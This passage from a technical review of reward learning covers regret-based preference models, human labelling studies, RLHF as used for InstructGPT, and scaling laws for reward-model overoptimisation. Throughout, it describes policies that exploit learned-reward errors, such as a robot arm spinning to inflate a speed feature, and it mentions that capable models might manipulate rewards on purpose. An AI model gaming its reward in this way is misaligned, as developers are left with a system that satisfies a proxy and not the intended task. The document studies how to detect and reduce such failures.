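The sums run over the steps of each clip. If actions have certain outcomes, the values of the intermediate states cancel, and the regret of a clip from state s₀ to state s_k is

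R(τ) = V*(s₀) − [Σ r(s, a) + V*(s_k)].

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the agent is five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model gives the first clip a 98 per cent chance of being preferred.

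The models also disagree about luck. If one clip shows someone buying a lottery ticket and winning, the summed-reward model favours it over a clip in which nobody buys a ticket. The regret model favours the second clip, because buying the ticket was a bad decision. For complete episodes from the same start, the models agree as long as actions have certain outcomes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares complete episodes for this reason, although it is then harder to work out which steps earned the reward. (*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates its labels and wanted them to resemble human ones.)

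Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited labels on all pairs of clips of a given length determine which policies are optimal. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the clip is optimal, so the highest-ranked clips contain all the optimal actions in every state. A fitted reward that reproduces the preference probabilities must rank the same clips highest, so it has the same optimal policies.

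Under the summed-reward model, recovering a suitable reward from comparisons can fail in three ways. If the judge never errs, the labels show only the order of the clips' total rewards, as Skalse and colleagues also found. If episodes vary in length, the undetectable constant can determine whether finishing the task is optimal. If each clip is a single step, the labels contain no information about how much to discount later rewards. The regret model avoids the problem with the constant because a constant large enough to change the best action also changes the clips' regret, and therefore the labels.

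This advantage requires more computation. V* depends on the reward being fitted, so in principle every change to θ requires a new plan. Knox and colleagues approximate V* by the best value among a fixed set of policies. They computed each policy's expected features beforehand, so its value under a new θ is a weighted sum of those features. The model also requires the judge to recognise optimal play, which is demanding. *SP3O* (2026), which presents a method for learning from clips without a reward model, objects that such a judge must know how the environment would respond to the best policy. Its own preference model requires this knowledge only for the policy being evaluated.

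### What people did in the delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested both models on a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, while roads, coins and roadblocks change the score by a point or two per step. They recruited 143 people online, explained the scoring to them and let them play. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The researchers excluded 58 people who did badly on questions about the game and 35 who had preferred a clip with a sheep collision. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences.

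Both models are special cases of a more general one, in which a clip's score is a weighted sum of its reward and the values of its first and last states. Knox and colleagues fitted these weights to the answers. The table shows the weights, scaled so that the weight on reward is 1, and the average loss on held-out answers.

| Model | Value at the start | Reward in the clip | Value at the end | Loss |
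|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Summed reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.620 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.573 |
| Fitted weights | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.548 |

People gave the value of the final state almost as much weight as the reward, which is strong evidence against the summed-reward model in this game. They gave the value of the starting state only about half the weight that the regret model predicts. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts a model by Marklund and Van Roy that counts the reward plus the value of the final state. People's weights fall midway between that model and the regret model.

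The differences in loss are modest. A model with a loss of 0.620 typically assigns a probability of 54 per cent to the answer a person gave, and one with a loss of 0.573 assigns 56 per cent. Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree, so the gap might be smaller for randomly chosen clips. Adding a constant chance of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, didn't improve any of the models.

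The choice of model mattered most when labels were scarce. The regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often when trained on about 18 to 90 human preferences, while both models always did with about 180 or more. The summed-reward model needed extra data to reach that level. It produced policies worse than random play when trained on only the first batch, so Knox and colleagues collected more pairs, in which some clips ended early. These pairs helped determine the constant in the reward, which clips of equal length could not.

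More limited evidence comes from *Residual Reward Models* (2025), in which five volunteers compared clips of robots with each clip's total reward displayed above it. In some comparisons most of them still chose the clip with the lower total, because the other looked clumsy or indirect. They may have been judging by something like regret, or valuing smooth movement, which the reward function left out. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to language models, on the grounds that people judge an unfinished chain of reasoning by where it is likely to lead.

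### Training the judges to fit the model

The people who label clips can also learn to follow whichever model the program assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). When they showed people each clip's summed reward or regret, answers moved towards the quantity shown. Teaching groups of ten people to calculate one of the quantities had the same effect. When people then judged a different game, training in summed reward still had an effect, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out. Even so, in that experiment the regret model fitted untrained people's answers better than the summed-reward model fitted the answers of people trained in summed reward.

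Changing only the question had a small effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not move them significantly towards regret. Each group had only nine people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

This result is relevant to the 2017 experiments, in which Christiano and colleagues told labellers to choose the clip in which better things happen and to consider only events they could see in it. That wording resembles the question about immediate outcomes, so these labellers may have judged more by summed reward than the players of the delivery game did. The Enduro labellers apparently looked ahead anyway, since they rewarded progress towards overtaking.

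### An advantage function in place of a reward

If people do judge by regret, it is puzzling that programs built on summed reward work so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. The advantage of an action is A(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), so the regret of a clip is minus the sum of its advantages. Substituting this into the regret model gives

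P(τ is preferred to τ′) = σ(Σ A(s, a) − Σ A(s′, a′)).

This is the summed-reward formula with A in place of r. Fitting the summed-reward model to such labels therefore produces an estimate of the advantage function, although the designer treats it as a reward.

The mistake is harmless if the estimate is exact. In every state, the best action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative one. The advantages a policy collects therefore sum to at most zero, and they reach zero only if it always chooses a best action. This means the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward. If each action in a state has only one possible outcome, A(s, a) equals r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s), where s′ is the next state. This is potential shaping with V* as the potential, and it makes learning easier because the agent sees at once whether an action was good. In 100 small grid worlds, Q-learning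 needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true reward.

An error that is the same for every action can still stop an agent from reaching its goal. In the example where every step has a reward of −1, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. Suppose the fitted estimates are both 1.2 too high, which comparisons of equally long clips can't rule out. A step away and a step back then add up to −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4, so an agent that maximises the total of these estimates will walk back and forth forever. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate in each state will still walk straight to the goal.

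Whether the agent gets stuck depends on the highest total it can earn on a loop, a path that returns to its starting state. If that total is positive, the agent avoids finishing. If all loops have negative totals, it finishes even when it would do better to carry on. Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the estimate in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total predicted which method did better.

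As a partial remedy, they add clips that continue past the end of an episode with zero-reward steps. These give the fit a fixed zero for comparison, which moves the highest estimate in each state closer to zero. Fixed-length episodes, such as those used by Christiano and colleagues, also remove the incentive to delay the end. When a language model's episode is a single response, there are no loops, and choosing the response with the highest estimate is correct under either interpretation.

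### Accurate reward models that produce bad policies

A reward model can also fail when the judge's preferences do follow summed reward. Tien and colleagues generated their labels from the true reward, so human psychology cannot explain the failures they found. Besides the feeding and scratching robots, they studied a simpler arm that has to reach a target. The learned reward ranked 96.6 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly, but under the policy trained on it, the arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. It reached the target in only 10 per cent of episodes, compared with 83 per cent under a policy trained on the true reward.

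They call such failures *causal confusion*, because the reward model relies on features that accompany success without causing it. In the reaching data, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning produced speeds far beyond any in the data, so the speed term outweighed everything else in the predicted reward despite its small weight. When they removed such irrelevant features from the model's input, the policy improved almost in proportion to the number removed. This didn't help the feeding robot, because its misleading feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, is one it needs for the task.

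Three other causes made matters worse:

- **Noisy labels.** The policies deteriorated when the judge made random errors, even errors that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Accuracy on held-out comparisons gave no warning. Some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5 per cent that had seen less data.
- **Missing information.** In a separate test of the feeding task, the robot succeeded in 97 per cent of episodes when the reward model could detect the food on the spoon, and in 4 per cent when it couldn't. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without this information.
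- **Complicated conditions.** A scratch counts only if the robot touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. More data and larger networks didn't help the reward model to learn this rule. Performance rose sharply once the input included a signal for a successful scratch.

Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the region covered by the data, using a second network to estimate how far the policy had moved outside it. The agent learned to exploit that network's errors too, and the results were even worse.

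### Harder search against a learned reward

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured how the damage grows with optimisation effort. Its planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. At every step it makes 256 noisy variations of that policy's plan, simulates each for 20 steps and scores it with the learned reward. It then averages the plans, weighting each in proportion to exp(score/λ), and carries out the first action. A low λ puts nearly all the weight on the best-scoring plans. The main tests use the exact simulator, so errors in predicting the environment do not affect their results.

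The table gives the true total reward for gentle search (λ = 3) and hard search (λ = 0.01).

| Task and labels | Imitating policy | Learned reward, gentle | Learned reward, hard | True reward, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping robot, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
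| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

In every row, harder search against the learned reward made the outcome worse. The hopping robot also did worse when the search used the true reward, because a 20-step plan is too short to reveal a coming fall. On a window-opening task, however, harder search helped with every number of labels tested.

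On the drawer task, the labeller's stated preferences agreed with the true ranking in 97.6 per cent of pairs, and the fitted reward predicted 97 per cent of held-out labels. But under hard search the robot did not open the drawer in any of 20 runs. The failure seems to come from the 55 pairs that the labeller couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true reward, the robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they left out those 55 pairs and ordered the rest correctly, it never opened the drawer. The planner's candidate plans are all variations on one plan, so it needs a reward that can rank plans that are nearly equally good.

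Held-out accuracy doesn't measure this ability. The drawer reward fitted to 500 synthetic labels predicted 88 per cent of held-out labels, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true rewards. A simple bound shows how much this matters. Let w_i be the weight of plan i relative to equal weighting, so that the average w_i is 1, and let s be the square root of the average of (w_i − 1)². If the errors in the scores have a standard deviation of e across the candidates, then

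|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ e·s.

Putting all the weight on the best of 256 plans gives s ≈ 16. If the scores are normally distributed, the top plan scores about three standard deviations above the average, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if e is less than about a fifth of a standard deviation.

An ensemble doesn't provide a reliable estimate of e. Its disagreement was too small by a factor of up to 2.8, because networks trained on the same labels make the same mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead estimated e from 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates, ranked by true reward, and limited the search accordingly. The robot then completed the drawer and plate tasks in every run, although it earned somewhat less than the imitating policy. In practice, a person would have to rank the pairs. When the labeller who had supplied the training data ranked them, the robot opened the drawer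 in only 5 of 10 runs, because the labeller repeated the mistakes in the training labels. When the other researcher ranked them, it succeeded in all 10.

New labels on the planner's own behaviour helped most. Using 250 of the 500 synthetic drawer labels on clips from the planner's episodes raised hard search's result from 504 to 834. Subtracting the ensemble's standard deviation from its average score raised this to 975, above the imitating policy's result, and the drawer opened in all 10 runs.

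## Language models trained on compared responses

Bakshi and Bose tested a planner that chose from 256 candidate plans at a time. A language model has vastly more possible responses to each prompt, so errors in a learned reward can do far more harm. Language is easier in other ways. The trajectory is the response, and each action is a token (a word or part of a word). Choosing a token appends it to the text, so the transitions are deterministic and the agent knows them exactly. Each preference label compares two complete responses to the same prompt, so most theory treats a whole response as a single action.

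### The reward model and the KL penalty

The reward function is usually a language model with an extra output that turns a prompt x and a response y into one number, r(x, y). If the judge preferred y to y′, that comparison adds

−ln σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

to the loss. This is the Bradley–Terry likelihood again, with a neural network in place of θ·φ(τ). The policy then maximises the expected learned reward minus a KL penalty of strength β:

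J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), with KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Both averages are over responses sampled from π. The reference policy π_ref is normally the model before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π gives more probability to responses that π_ref rarely produces.

This objective has an exact solution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

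where Z makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. To check it, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which for a single prompt becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only if π equals π*. Any other policy therefore scores lower than π* by β times its KL divergence from π*.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with these reference probabilities and learned rewards:

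| Response | Reference policy | Learned reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

The expected learned reward is 0.5 under the reference policy, 1.06 at β = 1 and 1.94 at β = 0.25. The KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.30 and then to 2.02.

Suppose the reward model overrates C, whose true reward is 0, and is right about A and B. The true expected reward is then the probability of B. As the penalty weakens, it rises from 0.30 to a peak of about 0.38 near β = 1.1, then falls to 0.05. The learned reward keeps rising past the peak, so this is a very small example of overoptimisation.

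For real prompts, Z is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute π* directly. Policy-gradient methods can approximate it, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the policy. *Best-of-n* sampling approximates it by drawing n responses from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest learned reward. Direct preference optimisation uses the formula for π* to avoid fitting a separate reward model.

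### InstructGPT and the place of preferences today

OpenAI brought this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to general instructions with InstructGPT, a version of its model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps that became the standard pipeline:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good responses, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The result served as the reference policy.
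2. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, for 33,000 prompts. OpenAI fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to all the pairs in each ranking.
3. PPO optimised the policy against that reward model on 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty.

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm in the KL penalty is a sum over tokens. OpenAI could therefore apply the penalty at each token, while giving the learned reward only at the end of the response.

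Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Optimisation lowered scores on some public language benchmarks, but mixing ordinary text prediction into the PPO updates removed most of that drop.

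The labellers agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time. If they all follow the same preference probabilities, even a perfect reward model could predict at most 84 per cent of their labels. Part of a reward model's error is therefore labelling noise that further training cannot remove.

Human preferences now supply only part of the reward. Programs can check the answers to many mathematics and coding problems, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses these checks as the reward. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the RLHF objective with the reward model replaced. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), rule-based and verifier rewards dominate in mathematical and logical reasoning, while learned reward models are used for open-ended prompts. Learned classifiers of success fall between these two kinds of reward.

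For tasks that are hard to check, the Chinese developer DeepSeek now uses a *generative reward model*, a language model that writes out its judgement, instead of training a reward model that outputs a single number, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Rubrics guide the judgement. The model being trained also acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human labels.

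The KL penalty has become optional in some of this work. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large projects from 2025 that trained reasoning models without it, one of them with rule-based rewards. How far a policy moves from the reference matters a great deal with a learned reward, but less with a correct rule, which leaves the policy less to exploit.

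### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring how true quality changes during training is expensive, because people would have to judge new responses at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90 per cent of these labels and optimised policies against the smaller models. They could then use the gold score as the measure of every policy's true quality, without paying for more labels.

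In both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The curves that fitted best were

- best-of-n: gold gain = d(a − b·d),
- reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(a − b·ln d),

with different constants a and b for each method. The constant a describes how fast quality rises at first, and b how strongly the errors of the reward model pull it down. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). Beyond that, all the gain is gone at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The second curve can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

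Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so this extended the range from about 6 to about 10. The curve therefore predicted results beyond the data used to choose it, although it has no derivation.

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before quality fell. In reinforcement learning, the constant a was nearly the same for every reward model size, and b shrank smoothly as size increased. More data also helped, but the constants did not vary with the amount of data in any simple way. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data brought a clear improvement, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making a single pass.

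Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This evidence is weak because it covers only two sizes.

Gao and colleagues also found that adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, so the penalty had an effect like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is not a consistent measure of optimisation across methods. A policy can change its wording a great deal, which increases the divergence, without changing its reward.

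### Noise and unfamiliar responses

One kind of error in the reward model is independent noise. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus normally distributed noise of the same variance, a response that scores 2 above average is on average only 1 better. Optimising the policy therefore raises the true reward by less than the learned reward, but still raises it, so such noise can't explain why quality eventually falls.

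Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the labelled data, the reward model may give longer answers higher rewards without limit. The policy eventually writes answers so long that extra length no longer makes them better, a problem Gao and colleagues had seen in other experiments with InstructGPT.

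New labels on the policy's own responses address this second problem. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, and that a and b stay the same. Adding up the gains gives

k·(d/k)·(a − b·ln(d/k)) = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

Retraining therefore adds b·d·ln k in total. The second stage adds 0.69·b·d and the fifth only 0.22·b·d. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, reported in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining also slowed overoptimisation, but each round helped less than the one before.

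The gold reward model can't reveal errors in the labels themselves. If people reward answers that only look right, a reward model that reproduces their judgements perfectly could still train the policy to give such answers. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### How much optimisation the data can support

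Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up the question of data that the 2022 study had left without a clean answer. Their theory gives every response an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation s. The best of m such responses is about s√(2 ln m) better than average. A policy with a KL budget of K can roughly pick the best of e^K responses, so it gains at most s√(2K). The labels impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and contain no information about any others, which limits the gain to

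s·√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the probability that a response is a possible answer to a given prompt. The smaller of the two limits applies, and some choices of comparisons come within a constant factor of it.

Under this law, the limit rises very slowly with more data. If p = 1, it is 3.8s for 600 comparisons and 5.2s for 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise it by 37 per cent. The KL budget should grow in proportion to ln M, or by about 2.3 units for every tenfold increase in comparisons. Calculating the budget itself from the theory requires p, which is unknown for real prompts.

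In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from these labels. For the smallest reward model under best-of-n, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, ln M explained 99.0 per cent, √M 80.3 per cent and M 57.1 per cent. Results were similar when labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed a third of them. The experiments selected among existing responses and did not train a policy. Larger data sets also had more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and the smallest had only two prompts, so part of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more labels.

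The theory explains why gains in true quality level off, but not why quality then falls. It assumes a reward model that gives each response the exact average of its true reward given the labels, so the predictions stay right on average however hard the policy optimises. A neural network doesn't guarantee this. In experiments from 2026 with newer models and other kinds of reward model, true quality still rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem in methods that fit no separate reward model. The shape of the curve has held up well, but its constants have to be measured again for each set-up.

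A KL penalty only limits how far the policy can follow a wrong reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it a last resort for this reason and recommends correcting the reward. One correction is pessimism. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a probability distribution over the reward of each response and derive the pessimistic reward

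r̃ = −β ln E[exp(−r/β)].

For large β this is close to the mean, and for small β it approaches the lowest possible reward. In between, it is roughly the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance. Three common rules for combining an ensemble of reward models are therefore versions of one formula.

In the three-response example, suppose the reward of C is equally likely to be 4 or 0, while the rewards of A and B are certain. The mean for C is still 2, but at β = 0.25 its pessimistic reward is 0.17. The best policy then chooses B 95 per cent of the time, which raises the true expected reward from 0.05 to 0.95. This works only because the distribution includes the true value of C. If every reward model in an ensemble had put C near 2, the formula would have changed almost nothing. Ensembles did make such shared mistakes in the robot experiments.

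### Why held-out accuracy is a weak guide

A developer choosing between reward models usually compares their accuracy on held-out pairs, but that accuracy may not hold for pairs drawn from the optimised policy. In the three-response example, B is truly better than A and C, which are equally good. The learned reward correctly ranks B above A but wrongly ranks C above B. Among pairs with a true winner, it is right 86 per cent of the time when they are drawn from the reference policy. When they are drawn from the best policy at β = 0.25, the same reward model is right 0.2 per cent of the time, because optimisation has moved the policy towards C and nearly all of those pairs contain it.

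Accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that these differences determine how fast a policy can learn. In a policy with a separate adjustable score for each response, raising the score of y changes the expected reward at the rate

π(y)·(r(y) − average reward).

For C under the reference policy, this rate is 0.1·(2 − 0.5) = 0.15. Rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 would rank the responses in the same order, but the rate would be only 0.0015. The KL penalty would also dominate, since dividing all rewards by 100 has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by 100.

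Multiplying the rewards by a constant would fix this case. But a reward model can also give rare responses very different rewards and all the likely ones nearly the same reward. Razin and colleagues therefore put reward models on a common scale and measure the *reward variance*, the variance of the reward over responses from the current policy. They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. Training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, and a reward model that works well for one policy may give nearly the same reward to all the likely responses of another.

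They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the true reward. They trained some reward models on pairs of the policy's own responses and others on responses from an existing data set. They also built one that ranks responses as the true reward does but shrinks the differences between their rewards.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the data set's responses |
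|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Fitted to half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Fitted to the data set's responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True ranking, shrunken gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The reward with the shrunken gaps improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. For roughly the first two passes over the prompts, one fitted reward model worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the data set's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, which included a reward built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because an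 inaccurate reward eventually stops improving the policy and may make it worse.

Best-of-n sampling depends only on the ranking, so accuracy should predict its results better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, confirmed this with a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling. They then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Very low scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models with scores from about 50 to 68 led to similarly good policies. The exceptions were reward models built on a different base model from the policy's, or trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of these produced much weaker policies despite top scores.

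Good best-of-n results don't guarantee good reinforcement learning. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three types of reward model did about equally well under best-of-n, but two of them soon led to falling gold scores under PPO. The benchmark in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models fit individual users. Its rankings correlated only weakly with later results, with a rank correlation of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, and two older benchmarks did worse.

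Generative reward models show the same gap. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some judges of short stories to give a verdict at once and others to write out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge at every size tested. But policies trained on preferences from the judges that answered at once wrote stories that the gold judge rated higher in seven of eight matched comparisons.

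With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and had dropped to 501 by the end. The other policy peaked at 961, a lead of 158 points over the first policy's peak, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 71 per cent of comparisons. Earlier, less accurate versions of the reasoning judge sometimes produced better policies than the final version. Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

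The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse for training. The gold judge had the same format and training method as the kind that did better, so it and those judges may miss the same flaws. A smaller test with a different judge was inconclusive.

### Exploring without a bonus

The agents in small environments used optimism or random noise to avoid neglecting good options. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that training on new comparisons requires neither if it includes a KL penalty. In each round, their agent draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, and a judge compares them. The agent then refits the reward by maximum likelihood and adopts the best policy for that estimate, with no bonus for uncertainty.

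This works because of two properties of the KL-penalised objective. First, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability of every response under π* is between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times its reference probability. The agent therefore never stops producing a response that the reference policy produces, whatever the estimated rewards, so it keeps receiving labels that could correct a mistaken estimate.

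Second, small errors reduce the penalised objective very little. Suppose β = 1 and two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy. If the estimated reward for one is 0.2 too high, the agent chooses it 55 per cent of the time, and the loss in the penalised objective is 0.0050. An error of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.0012, a quarter as much. Errors typically shrink as 1/√t after t rounds, so the loss per round shrinks as 1/t, and the total over N rounds grows only as ln N. Without the penalty, the loss is roughly proportional to the error, and the total grows as √N.

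The regret bound is of order exp(1/β)·d·ln(mN/δ), where m is the number of candidate reward functions, d measures their complexity and δ is the allowed chance of failure. A bound of the same order in N holds for judges whose preferences fit no reward function. The factor exp(1/β) is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Malik and colleagues trained with β = 0.05, which would make it about 5 × 10⁸ even if rewards differed by at most 1. The proof shows that the policy eventually explores enough without a deliberate exploration method, but not that it does so within a realistic number of labels when the penalty is weak. In the simulations, which used six possible actions and β = 1, the plain estimate had only slightly higher regret than optimism.

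The plain estimate works here partly because the agent can ask for new labels. It can fail on a fixed set of comparisons, which is why Zhu and colleagues needed pessimism. But Wu and colleagues also prove a result for the plain estimate on fixed data, provided the comparisons cover the responses of the reference policy. Every possible best policy stays within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference, so such data cover the best policy too. The number of comparisons needed then grows as 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable loss, but with a factor of exp(2/β).

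The earlier example with 1,000 comparisons of A and B and only one of C illustrates this condition. The fitted rewards were 0 for A, −0.41 for B and 1.96 for C, although C was truly the worst. If the reference policy chooses each action as often as it appears in the data, C has a reference probability of 0.0005. At β = 1, the best policy for the fitted reward then chooses C 0.4 per cent of the time, so the mistake hardly matters. If the reference policy chose all three equally often, the data would no longer cover it, and the agent would choose C 81 per cent of the time. A weak penalty causes the same failure even with the first reference policy. At β = 0.1, the factor exp(1.96/β) is more than 300 million, and the agent chooses C almost every time because of one label.

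## Success classifiers for reasoning, software agents and robots

Comparisons suit tasks in which one response is somewhat better than another. In many other tasks, an attempt either succeeds or fails, such as when an agent repairs a program or a robot stands a bottle upright. A developer can collect attempts labelled as successes or failures and fit a neural network f to them with the cross-entropy loss, so that σ(f(τ)) estimates the probability that attempt τ succeeded. This network is called an *outcome reward model*, or success classifier, and its output becomes the reward at the end of each new attempt.

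### Mathematics: choosing answers, then training on them

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to predict whether a solution to a school-level word problem is correct. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on 7,500 problems with worked solutions, then had it write 100 new solutions to each problem. A program marked a solution as correct if its final answer matched the reference, which gave about 750,000 labels without further human work. Some solutions marked correct reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The classifier, a separate model, learned to predict the label after every token of a solution. Its default loss was squared error, and using cross-entropy instead made a negligible difference. Both losses are smallest on average when the prediction equals the true probability of success.

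Cobbe and colleagues used the classifier only to choose answers. For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, and the one the classifier scored highest became the answer. With 6 billion parameters in each model, this method slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that answered once. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400, then declined. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a longer search finds wrong solutions that the classifier scores highly.

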